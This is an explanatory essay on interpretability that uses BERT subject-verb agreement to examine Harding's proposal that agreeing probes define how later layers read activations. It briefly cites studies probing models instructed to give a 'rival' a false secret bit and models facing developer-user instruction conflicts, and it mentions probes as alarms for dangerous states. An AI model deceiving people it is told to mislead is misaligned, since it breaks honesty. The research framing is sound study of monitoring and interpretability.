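# Using probes as proxies for how a neural network reads its own activations

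## Probes and the problem of a network's own reading

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to neuroscience, where experimenters had long trained classifiers on recordings of brain activity. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), researchers on language models took it up around 2015. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what goes on inside a network.

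A probe that predicts a property well shows that the property can be recovered from the network's activations. How the rest of the network reads those activations is a separate and harder question, because no part of the network outputs the answer. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, 2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed using probes to study this question too, by letting them stand in for the network's later processing.

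One sentence, taken from Harding, will serve as the example throughout:

> The man with the children [MASK] at us.

The network here is BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in hidden words, marked by [MASK]. The verb has to agree with "man", not the nearer noun "children", so BERT gets the sentence right if it gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Researchers have long used agreement across an intervening phrase to test whether a model tracks syntax, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies the same sentence type in the Pythia family of language models.

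### Cutting the network in two

BERT is a transformer that turns each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard version, and passes these vectors through 12 layers. Each layer computes an update for every position in the sentence, partly by using attention to draw on the vectors at other positions, and adds the update to the vector already there. The running total at a position is called the residual stream.

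At a given layer and position, say layer 6 at the word "man", the 768 numbers in the residual stream form the activation vector, which Harding writes as h(s) for an input sentence s. Everything that produced the vector is the upstream part of the network, and whatever takes the vector as input is the downstream component. Here the downstream component is layers 7 to 12 and the final step that turns vectors into word probabilities, but it could also be a single attention head in layer 7. This division is slightly simplified, because the later layers also take in the vectors at all the other positions, which have to be treated as background when the question is about this one.

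The pattern of activations is the set of vectors the network produces at the chosen point, one for each sentence in the task. The set matters more than any single vector, for a reason explained below.

### What a probe measures

A property here is a finite set of labels. For the grammatical number of the subject, the labels are "singular" and "plural", and each sentence has one true label. When the label is uncertain, a sentence can instead have a true distribution over labels. A probe takes an activation vector and returns a probability for each label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of the vector's 768 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

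To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled sentences, keeps the network's weights fixed, and adjusts the probe's weights to reduce its cross-entropy loss. For one sentence, that loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the true label. If the probe assigns "singular" a probability of 0.9 for the sentence about the man, the loss is about 0.15 bits (using logarithms to base 2). An even split gives a loss of 1 bit, and a confident mistake, with a probability of 0.01 on the true label, gives a loss of about 6.6 bits. The researcher then computes the average loss on sentences not used in training and counts the probe as successful if this average falls below a chosen threshold. Held-out sentences are essential because a probe with enough free weights can reduce its training loss by memorising the training examples, and a low loss achieved that way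 is not evidence about the network.

Why should a low loss mean that the activations carry information? Two quantities from information theory are needed. The entropy of the property, H(Z), is the average uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

If the label Z records whether a subject is singular or plural, and both are equally common, its entropy H(Z) is 1 bit. The conditional entropy, H(Z | h), is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the activation vector h is known. The mutual information, I(Z; h), is the difference between the two entropies, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label.

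Nobody can compute H(Z | h) directly, because that would take the true probability of each label given each possible vector. But a probe's loss can never be lower than it, on average. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the argument, which fits in two lines:

$$\text{expected loss} = H(Z \mid h) + \text{expected KL divergence} \;\ge\; H(Z \mid h)$$

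$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \text{expected loss}$$

The KL divergence in the first line measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true probabilities given the vector, and it is never negative. So if a probe has an expected loss of 0.2 bits on a balanced property, the mutual information is at least 0.8 bits. If the property is unbalanced, with nine subjects in ten singular, H(Z) is only about 0.47 bits, and the same loss gives a lower bound of about 0.27 bits. In practice, researchers estimate the expected loss by averaging over held-out sentences, and the estimate improves with the number of sentences.

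The bound holds in only one direction, so a high loss may mean that the information is missing or just that this probe was poor.

### Information that is present and information that is used

If a probe can find the subject's number at layer 6 of BERT, the information is present there, but BERT may not use it. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if no two words in context ever yield exactly the same vector, which is a safe assumption with hundreds of real-valued dimensions, then BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the original sentence does. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call the same difficulty "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough classifier could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects.

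Restricting probes to simple ones helps with this, but a probe can still find information that the network's task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 100,000 sentence pairs in which every subject was singular, so number could not help with the task. Probes nevertheless predicted subject number from the trained networks' activations with 76 to 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about as well on networks trained on ordinary data. Much of this information seems to have come from the word vectors that the networks started with. When the team used random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 67 and 70 per cent, still well above chance.

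These networks were older and smaller than BERT, but probes can also find information that BERT doesn't use, even about a property that matters to the task. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on agreement sentences like those used here, where the network cannot choose the right verb without the subject's number. A linear probe could extract nearly all the information about a noun's number from the vector at that noun, at every layer, but erasing the information there hurt BERT's choice of verb only up to layer 8. In the later layers, a probe can extract the number of "man" from the vector at "man" as easily as before, but the verb no longer depends on that vector for the number. By then the information has been passed to other positions. Barez and colleagues call such information "leftover".

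In the most vivid cases, a network gives the wrong answer even though the right one is available inside it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that assigns one word to a first key and another word to a second, with filler in between, and then asked for the first key's word. When Qwen2.5-3B picked a wrong candidate at a distance of 256 tokens, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the correct word 74 per cent of the time, against roughly 2 per cent by chance. Almost nothing follows the final layer except the step that produces word probabilities, so there is little room for the information to have been lost elsewhere.

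Karim and colleagues put the distinction in terms of mutual information. Available information is what the activation vector carries about the correct answer, and used information is what the model's output carries about it. Used information can never exceed available information, because processing a vector cannot add information about the answer. If any probe's predictions carry more information about the answer than the model's output does, some of the available information went unused. The test is coarse because it tracks only what survives to the output, so it can miss a component midway through the network that responds to a property whose effects a later layer cancels.

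Whether a network uses information also depends on which component is examined. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. On four harder versions of the task, a linear probe accounted for 71 to 89 per cent of the variance in nesting depth, and removing the corresponding direction from the residual stream did not reduce the models' accuracy. But when the team removed probe-aligned directions from the vectors that set the attention weights, attention to the matching bracket fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attention step did respond to those directions, so the residual-stream result alone would not have justified concluding that the network doesn't use depth.

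Probes can still be useful when all that matters is whether a property is present. A classifier that can detect a dangerous state from a model's activations may be enough to raise an alarm, regardless of how the model uses those activations. Explaining behaviour requires more. For a property to explain why BERT predicted "waves", extractability is, in the words of Lasri and colleagues, "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition".

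### Known arithmetic, no verdict

An alternative to using a probe is to look directly at what the downstream component does with the vector. This is easy in one sense, because a researcher can print every multiplication that layers 7 to 12 of an artificial network perform on the vector at "man". But Harding argues that a researcher can learn very little about higher-level properties from this complete low-level description. For example, no single number in the printout means "subject: singular, 97 per cent".

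The same 768 activation values carry information about the noun's number, its meaning, its place in the sentence's structure and much else. A transformer's later layers process all of this at once, in the same matrix multiplications, without ever producing a separate prediction for any one property. If the downstream component instead consisted of a probe followed by further computation on the probe's output, one could find the probe, look up its prediction for any sentence, and change that prediction by hand to see what followed.

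BERT's final output doesn't show that the vector at "man" in layer 6 was responsible for the verb form either. A preference for "waves" over "wave" shows only that the network as a whole treated the subject as singular. Lasri and colleagues found that information about the subject's number mostly reaches the verb indirectly, through other words. Blocking attention from the masked verb to the subject lowered agreement accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, while blocking attention to the subject from every word lowered it by up to 40. There is therefore no single point in the network where the verb gets the subject's number.

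It is also unclear what it means for a single vector to indicate something. Mutual information is a property of the whole pattern of activations, so a single vector, which doesn't vary, has no mutual information with anything. According to Harding, individual messages are informative only relative to a decoding scheme, a rule that matches vectors to labels. A successful probe is one such rule, but explaining BERT requires the rule that the downstream component uses, if it has one, and nobody has written that rule down. The network's reading of a vector is the label, or distribution over labels, that the vector indicates under the downstream component's rule. "Reading" here doesn't imply inner understanding, only that later layers process the input as they would process one with that label.

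Harding comes to this problem from the philosophy of cognitive science, where much turns on when a part of a system represents something. The paper takes three widely accepted conditions and tries to make them testable on networks:

- **Information:** the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent the property of a particular input.

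Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. A successful probe is enough to establish Information, by the two-line argument above. The other two conditions cannot be stated precisely without some account of how the network reads its activations. Testing Use requires removing the information as the downstream component decodes it, and a given probe may decode it differently. A vector can misrepresent "man" as plural only if the downstream component decodes the vector as indicating something, which can then be wrong. Harding therefore asks what all the successful probes that could plausibly stand in for the component's decoder agree on, rather than trying to identify the one true decoder.

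## Defining the reading by agreement among successful probes

Harding's definition starts from one activation vector and one probe. On its own, the vector at "man" has no mutual information with anything, but a probe's prediction from it has an entropy. Harding takes the negative of that entropy as the amount of information the vector carries about a property relative to the probe g:

$$-H\big(g(h(s))\big)$$

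With two labels, the value ranges from −1 bit, when the probe splits its prediction evenly, to 0, when it puts all the probability on one label. Adding 1 bit to every value would avoid negative amounts of information and give a scale from 0 to 1, but only the comparisons matter, and they would stay the same.

The measure depends on how certain a probe is, whether or not the probe is correct. A probe that gives "plural" a probability of 0.95 for the man has the same entropy, 0.29 bits, as a probe that gives "singular" 0.95. This is deliberate, because a vector that misrepresents the man as plural still carries information about number, even though that information is wrong.

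If a probe's probabilities were exactly the true ones given each vector, its average entropy over all the sentences would equal the conditional entropy H(Z | h). Real probes are not this accurate. An overconfident probe can have low entropy on every vector and still often be wrong, and only its loss on held-out sentences will show this.

### Why one probe is not enough

Harding doesn't expect any single probe to match the way BERT's later layers decode number, since those layers never isolate one property.

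There is also the practical difficulty that training produces many successful probes, which can look very different from each other. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes ten linear probes for toxic text, each trained on a different sample of 500 comments from one dataset. The average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

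The direction a probe finds also depends on the training method. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, and used three standard methods to find a direction in the activations that predicts which instruction the model will follow. The methods reached 81, 97 and 92 per cent accuracy at their best layers, but the average similarity between pairs of directions ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. The 81 per cent probe is weak evidence, because a classifier given only the type and direction of the conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80 per cent. But even the two more accurate probes had a similarity of only 0.30.

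Changing a single setting can change which features a probe relies on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, varied the penalty on large weights in a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent, but the 30 features with the most weight changed a great deal. The unpenalised probe and the most heavily penalised one shared only 7 per cent of the features in their combined lists. The team dropped this kind of probe from its main analysis because the features it relied on depended on an arbitrary choice.

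Probes with different weights can still make the same predictions. Suppose two of the 768 numbers in the vector always have the same value. One probe could put all its weight on the first and another could put all its weight on the second. Their weight vectors would be perpendicular, but their predictions would be identical on every sentence. So it makes sense to compare probes by their predictions, as Harding's definition does, rather than by their weights.

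### The definition

Harding treats every probe that is both successful and a plausible model of the downstream component as a proxy for it. The component then reads a vector as indicating a distribution q over the labels just when all the proxies predict q:

$$\text{the component reads } h(s) \text{ as } q \iff g(h(s)) = q \text{ for every proxy } g$$

Here q might be "singular 0.95, plural 0.05". Harding's conditions on interventions also apply to every proxy; the ablate condition, for example, requires them all to become less certain.

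Requiring every proxy to agree, rather than most of them or the best one, means that we don't need to know which proxy matches the network's own rule. Suppose that BERT's later layers decode number by some rule, and that one of the proxies matches it. If all the proxies give "singular" a probability of 0.95, the matching one does too. This argument is valid, and it is what makes the proposal attractive.

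The other direction is less convincing. If the proxies disagree, BERT's rule may still give a definite prediction that the researcher doesn't know. But because the definition is an "if and only if", it would follow that BERT has no reading in this case, which is a conclusion about the network drawn from the researcher's ignorance of its decoder. The definition is easier to accept as a cautious rule about what researchers may assert than as an account of what happens inside BERT.

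Harding explains that the proxies have to be successful because the tests concern a component that can successfully handle information about the property, and a probe that fails to predict the property does not model such a component. Harding also draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a correlation matters to representation only if a system could exploit it and if it holds for a single underlying reason rather than by coincidence. A successful probe provides evidence of both conditions, since it exploits the correlation and does so on sentences that were not in its training data.

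Successful probes can disagree only to a limited extent. With two labels, two probes disagree about a sentence only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. If each errs on 2 per cent of sentences, they disagree on at most 4 per cent. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a bound of this kind for classifiers that perform almost equally well. The guarantee weakens as probes are added. Among ten probes that each err on 2 per cent of sentences, there could be some disagreement on up to 20 per cent.

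Less accurate probes may not all agree on even one input. Marx and colleagues construct a set of 100 points on which four linear classifiers each reach 75 per cent accuracy, the best possible for a linear rule. Any two of them disagree on half the points, and on every point one classifier disagrees with the other three. If these classifiers were the proxies, no vector would have a reading. On real data about criminal reoffending, the same team found that a classifier only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one contradicted it for more than 17 per cent of people, and that the choice among such classifiers affected the predictions for 44 per cent. Reoffending is much harder to predict than the number of a noun, so probes should agree more often than this, but near-equal accuracy alone guarantees little agreement.

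### Three probes and one vector

Suppose a researcher has three proxies for subject number at layer 6 and applies them to the vector at "man".

| Proxy | Probability of "singular" | Entropy (bits) | Information relative to the proxy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.97 | −0.97 |

If B and C had also given 0.95, the later layers would read the vector as "singular 0.95, plural 0.05". The reading is the whole distribution, so concluding that "BERT reads the man as singular" also requires deciding how much probability is enough.

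If we leave out C, A and B still differ by five percentage points, so strictly there is no q that both predict, and therefore no reading. That seems absurd, because hardly any claim about BERT would depend on the difference. The KL divergence, which Harding uses elsewhere to compare predictions, is only about 0.02 bits from A to B.

With C included, the proxies disagree substantially. The divergence from A to C is about 0.48 bits, twenty times that from A to B, and C is close to guessing. The definition therefore gives no reading here, even with a small tolerance for disagreement. A weaker claim still holds, because every proxy gives "singular" a probability of at least 0.60. This claim goes beyond Harding's definition but follows its logic, since it is true whichever proxy matches BERT. The same logic doesn't support the average of the three predictions, 0.82, because none of the proxies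 predicts it.

Comparing entropies would not be enough to establish agreement. If C had given "singular" a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.60, it would have favoured "plural" but still had an entropy of 0.97 bits.

The researcher can't dismiss C as a bad probe on this evidence. Success is an average over sentences, and a probe with a low average loss can be unsure about one of them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows two classifiers with average losses of 0.41 and 0.42 that give the same yes-or-no answer in every case, but for one case the first gives a probability of 9.3 per cent and the second gives 40 per cent.

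### How much agreement is enough

Two separately trained probes will almost never output exactly the same probabilities, so the definition needs a tolerance to be applied in practice. Harding describes the framework as an idealised target for experiments to approximate, and suggests approximating "every" by training several successful probes and treating them as a sample of all the proxies. Harding doesn't specify how close their predictions must be.

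Work on near-equal classifiers already offers a way to define this agreement. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use two numbers. The first, ε, is how much worse than a baseline classifier another classifier may perform and still count as a competitor. The second, δ, is how far a competitor's probability for a given case may differ from the baseline's before the two conflict. They also record the lowest and highest probability that any competitor gives the case. With proxy A as the baseline and δ set at 0.10, B does not conflict with A, but C does. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that a user can decline to make a prediction when classifiers conflict. A researcher could likewise decline to attribute a reading when proxies conflict.

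The right δ depends on the claim. The difference between 0.90 and 0.95 hardly matters to someone asking whether BERT treated the subject as singular, but it could matter to someone asking how confident the later layers were. Marx and colleagues compute disagreement for every value of ε instead of choosing one, which shows whether a result depends on the threshold. Plotting disagreement against ε would be useful for probes too.

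A sample of probes can also be misleading. Ten probes trained in the same way may agree because the training procedure favours similar solutions, while other, equally successful probes would disagree. Marx and colleagues criticise methods that sample classifiers for this reason, since they may underestimate how much classifiers conflict.

A better approach is to search for a successful probe that disagrees. For each case, Watson-Daniels and colleagues train the best classifier they can that gives that case a chosen probability, then check whether its performance is still within ε. Their method covers logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. Applied to BERT, it would mean training the best linear probe that gives "singular" a probability of at most 0.50 for the man. If that probe failed the success threshold, no successful linear probe would give "singular" a probability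 that low. This would be far stronger evidence than ten probes that happened to agree.

### Too few proxies and too many

The definition gives contradictory results when there are no proxies. If nobody can train a successful probe for some property, then "every proxy predicts q" is true of any q, because there is no proxy to contradict it. The definition would then imply that BERT reads the vector as certainly singular and also as certainly plural. This is why the Information condition has to hold first. Harding separately distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all, and places patterns that carry no information in the second group.

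Even when Harding's information condition is met, though, the proxy set can be empty. The condition requires only that some probe succeed, and the only successful probes might be too elaborate to meet the plausibility requirement. A safer rule is to require at least one proxy before attributing a reading.

With one proxy, every vector has a definite reading, which is whatever that probe predicts. Each further proxy can only remove definite readings. A researcher who admits more probes to be careful will therefore find fewer definite readings, and could recover them by dropping probes.

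The problem becomes severe at the far end. Suppose the success threshold applies to average loss over 1,000 held-out sentences, including the one about the man. If a probe changed its prediction for this sentence alone, from 0.95 "singular" to 0.05, its loss on the sentence would increase by about 4.2 bits and its average loss by about 0.004 bits. The probe would still count as successful unless it was already very close to the threshold.

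A linear probe's prediction at "man" can be changed without affecting its predictions for the other held-out vectors, provided the vector at "man" is not a weighted sum of them. There is then a direction perpendicular to all the other vectors but not to this one, and adding that direction to the probe's weights changes only this prediction. This will usually be possible with 768 dimensions and fewer than 768 other sentences. So if the proxy set contained every successful linear probe, hardly any vector would have a reading.

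The definition works only if it excludes these artificial probes that disagree with the others, for example by limiting the size of their weights or requiring proxies to come from ordinary training. It therefore depends heavily on what "plausible" means. Harding suggests that plausibility might require linearity and small size, among other things, but leaves the full list as an open problem.

The choice of sentences matters as much as the choice of probes. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) told language models a secret bit, 0 or 1, and instructed them to report it truthfully to an ally and to give a rival the opposite. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one. Two such probes for Llama-3.1-8B, trained under different system prompts, both classified every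 held-out ally conversation correctly. Jayabahu then measured how often each probe gave a higher score to a rival conversation where the bit was 1 than to one where it was 0, with 0.5 as chance. One probe scored 0.986 and the other 0.080, so the second ranked nearly all such pairs backwards.

If the task includes only ally conversations, both probes succeed and the data don't favour either. Once the held-out set includes rival conversations, the second probe fails and is excluded. The same problem could arise with the agreement sentences. If the subject and the noun nearest the verb always had the same number, a probe for the subject's number would be indistinguishable from a probe for the nearest noun's number. We can distinguish them using sentences like the one about the man and the children, where the two nouns differ in number.

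A reading is therefore always relative to a task. Harding accepts this, and stipulates the task to avoid the harder question of what a network's outputs are really about. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) objects that representations in a network should help to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps to explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other. The objection is especially strong for readings, because adding sentences to the task can change which probes succeed, and therefore the reading of the vector at "man", even though BERT's later layers do exactly what they did before. A broad and varied task makes such changes less likely but cannot rule them out.

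### When the component misreads a good vector

Because researchers train probes on the true labels, this definition can give the wrong answer when a network misreads its own activations. Suppose layers 1 to 6 of BERT correctly encode "man" as singular, but layers 7 to 12 process the vectors of certain singular nouns, including "man", as plural. The probes all predict "singular" because they learned from the true labels. Under the definition, the later layers therefore read the vector as "singular", even though they process the sentence as if its subject were plural.

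In Yetman's everyday example, someone who consistently follows an accurate map while holding it the wrong way round will consistently get lost, but the error is in how they use the map. Yetman concludes that a representation can support either reliable success or reliable failure, depending on the procedure that uses it, and therefore drops Harding's Misrepresentation condition. This is a problem for probes because they examine only the representation, not how the network uses it.

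Training would probably have removed a complete reversal, because it adjusts both halves of the network together and the reversal would make BERT get nearly every verb wrong. A misreading confined to unusual inputs could survive. This may have happened on the prompts where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word although Karim and colleagues' probe recovered the right one from its final layer. If other proxies agreed with that probe, then under the definition the model's last step would count as reading the right word, even though the model output the wrong one.

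One possible reply uses Harding's test for misrepresentation, in which a researcher changes the vector so that the proxies' predictions move towards the true label, keeps other properties nearly unchanged, and checks whether the output improves. If the later layers are misreading a good vector, the proxies' predictions are already close to the true label, so there is little to correct. Pushing the vector further towards "singular" might even strengthen the later layers' reading of the subject as plural. Since the output would not improve, the researcher would rightly conclude that the vector at "man" was not at fault.

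But the output might also fail to improve because the verb doesn't depend on this vector, or because the error arises at another word. Changing the vector to move the proxies' outputs towards "plural" would help to distinguish these cases. If BERT then switched from "wave" to the correct "waves", the later layers would be interpreting the vector in reverse, whereas no change would suggest that they weren't using it. Interventions can thus catch the misreading, but they do so by contradicting the proxies about what the component reads, which is the one thing the definition uses the proxies to determine.

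Training probes on the network's own outputs would not solve the problem either, because the probes would then be predicting which verb BERT will choose. Their agreement with BERT's behaviour would no longer be independent evidence.

### What a component could decode and what it does decode

The most basic objection is that probing is correlational, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out. Any number of probes can agree about information that BERT ignores. Harding writes only that proxies stand for ways the downstream component "could" decode the information.

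The definition doesn't require a reading to have any causal effect, so it can count information as read even when the network doesn't use it. For example, Lasri and colleagues found unused number information in BERT's later layers. If all the proxies agreed about it, then by this definition the last few layers would read the vector at "man" as "singular", even though the choice of verb no longer depended on that information.

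The argument for requiring every proxy to agree depends on the premise that the component's own rule matches one of the proxies. The premise fails if the component doesn't decode the property, decodes it badly, or uses a kind of rule that the plausibility requirement wrongly excludes. Training more probes cannot show that the premise holds.

Success at prediction is also a poor guide to which direction a network responds to. Balp-Straffon and colleagues took the direction at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B that best separated the two outcomes on a subset of four conflicts, and added it to the activations as the model ran. The share of coherent responses that followed the developer's instruction rose only from 13.2 to 15.6 per cent. The average of four probes, each trained on one conflict, separated the outcomes less well but raised the share to 53 per cent.

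Harding supplies the missing causal step by testing behaviour. To show that BERT uses information about number, a researcher intervenes so that every proxy becomes less certain about number, leaves other properties nearly unchanged, and checks that the output gets worse "in an expected way". A referee gives the example of a model completing "the man with the children", which assigns 99 per cent to "is" and 1 per cent to "are" before the intervention. If it assigns 50 per cent to each afterwards, the output has got worse in the expected way, because it no longer favours the singular. If it assigns 99 per cent to "was" and 1 per cent to "were", the output may well be worse, but only the tense has changed and it still favours the singular.

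The 2023 version of Harding's paper required only that the output get worse, so the change of tense could have counted as evidence that the model uses number. In the later version, an unexpected effect is a sign that the intervention disturbed some other property. The researcher also has to predict which sentences the intervention should affect. A sentence with a verb like "waved", which has the same form for singular and plural subjects, should show little change.

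With these tests, an experiment can contradict a reading. If all the proxies predict "singular" and the later layers rely on the same information, then making the proxies uncertain should bring the probabilities of "waves" and "wave" closer together, and moving the proxies towards "plural" should favour "wave". Both results would be good evidence that BERT's choice of verb depends on information in the vector that the proxies also use.

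Passing both tests would not be evidence for the figure of 0.95, because a component that only sorted subjects into singular and plural, with no degrees in between, could also pass them. To test the figure, a researcher would have to move the proxies to intermediate values, such as 0.70, and see whether BERT's verb probabilities changed accordingly. Harding suggests interventions with such targets but knew of no published experiment that had tried them.

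## Choosing probes that can stand in for the component

Harding's definition leaves the researcher to choose which component of BERT reads the activations and which probes are plausible models of that component. The researcher has to choose the component first, because a probe that models one attention head well may model six whole layers poorly.

### Fixing the component

For the vector at "man" in layer 6, the smallest candidate is a single attention head in layer 7. A head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices. Two of the results, the query and the key, determine how much each position attends to every other position. The third, the value, is the content that the head passes along. So the head passes a linear function of the vector at "man" to another word, scaled by an attention weight. All of layer 7 is a larger candidate, which also includes a nonlinear feed-forward network.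 The largest is everything from layer 7 to the output, which has more than 40 million weights.

A small component is easier to model, but its contribution to the task is hard to see because its output isn't a verb. The later layers together produce the verb, but only after many intermediate steps. Harding worries that backup mechanisms could cancel the effect of changing an early vector. The change might also push the vector so far from its usual values that the network behaves strangely, and this could get worse with every layer.

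Harding suggests looking at the effect after each layer with the logit lens, which takes a vector from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and feeds it straight into the network's final step, where vectors are turned into word probabilities. The tuned lens refines this by first applying a correction learned for each layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), since middle layers may not use quite the same format as the last one.

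In our example, the researcher would change the vector at "man", apply the lens at the masked position, and compare the probabilities of "waves" and "wave" after layer 7, layer 8 and so on. If the preference for "waves" dropped at layer 9 and was back by layer 12, the later layers would have compensated, and the researcher would miss this by looking only at the final output. The researcher can then treat each layer in turn as the downstream component, with its own proxies. Lasri and colleagues found that information about number mostly reaches the verb through other words, so the effect may take several layers to appear.

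However, a lens can miss information in the activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. In ten of 72 combinations of model and task, the vectors worked even though neither lens could recover the answer. A small nonlinear probe recovered it in five of the ten. So while a change in the lens's output is good evidence that an intervention had an effect at that layer, no change is only weak evidence that it had none.

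### Linear probes only

Harding first considers limiting proxies to linear probes, which multiply the vector by a matrix and convert the result directly into probabilities. This limit is clearly right when the component is linear, like the value step of an attention head. Harding also cites evidence that highly nonlinear networks often decode properties linearly.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear probes can find features because the parts of a transformer communicate largely through linear maps. If such a map reads a feature by multiplying the vector h by fixed weights w, any two vectors that give the same output can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information about the feature must therefore lie in the same subspace in every context, where a linear probe can find it. The argument is sound, but it assumes that a linear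 map reads the feature, so it doesn't cover features that only a nonlinear part of the network reads.

The same team trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its usual linear output step with a small nonlinear network. This output network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. We know that the downstream component here is the output network and that it reads the answer. But a researcher who allowed only linear probes would have an empty proxy set and would have to conclude that the component doesn't read the answer.

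*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar evidence from language, where a nonlinear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. A linear probe can also fail because the researcher's labels don't match the network's, as happened with a model trained on the board game Othello.

Researchers often infer too much from a linear probe's success. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) trains linear probes to predict how demanding a prompt is, on a six-level scale, and concludes from their success that the signal is "readable by subsequent components of the network". That is fair for any component that can apply a suitable linear map, but the probes' success doesn't show that any component applies one.

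Training a small nonlinear probe alongside the linear one is an easy way to check whether linearity matters in a given case. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for models of formal tasks such as matching brackets. The nonlinear probe scored 0.969 and the linear one 0.961. In models with a different training target, the nonlinear probe recovered nothing extra.

### The smallest probe that does the job

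Harding's size constraint removes a probe from the proxy set if a smaller probe of the same family is at least as successful. Its purpose is to exclude spare capacity, which lets a probe perform computations that the network hasn't. For linear probes, size means the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe uses. For probes with hidden layers, it means the number of hidden units.

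But nothing requires the component to be economical. Training never rewarded BERT's later layers for reading number with as few weights as possible. If the vector carries number in two places, the smallest probe may use one copy while the later layers use both. (Harding mentions dropout probes, which train with random parts of the vector blanked out, as a possible remedy.)

For a property with two labels, such as "singular" and "plural", the constraint doesn't distinguish between linear probes. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two labels' scores, so a single direction is always enough. The constraint doesn't rule out the artificial probes described earlier, because adding an extra direction to a probe's weights still gives a single direction.

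To exclude those probes, a researcher has to limit the size of the weights. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) does this by penalizing the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values. When the probe uses only one direction, the nuclear norm is proportional to the length of its weight vector. Doubling every activation would halve the weights a probe needs, so it makes sense to rescale the activations to a standard range before setting the limit.

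### No memorising

A probe with many weights can succeed by recognising individual words and remembering their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. For part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, it works like this:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary one tag at random, drawing common tags more often than rare ones.
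2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train a probe with the same architecture and settings on these random labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this from the accuracy of the probe for the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The tags are random, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention.

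| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but over 20 points less selective. It also made different mistakes, often tagging singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it was combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper name". A probe like this would be a bad proxy for how BERT reads number unless BERT made the same mistake.

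Harding sees control tasks as a way to narrow down the proxy set, assuming that the downstream component couldn't be memorising. I think that assumption is too strong for BERT's later layers, which have plenty of capacity to memorise. No general rule determines that "children" is plural, so some part of BERT has to store that fact. If layers 1 to 6 retrieve it, the later layers don't need to. But if layer 6 passes on only the identity of the word, the later layers have to retrieve the fact themselves, and a memorising probe is the right kind of proxy for them.

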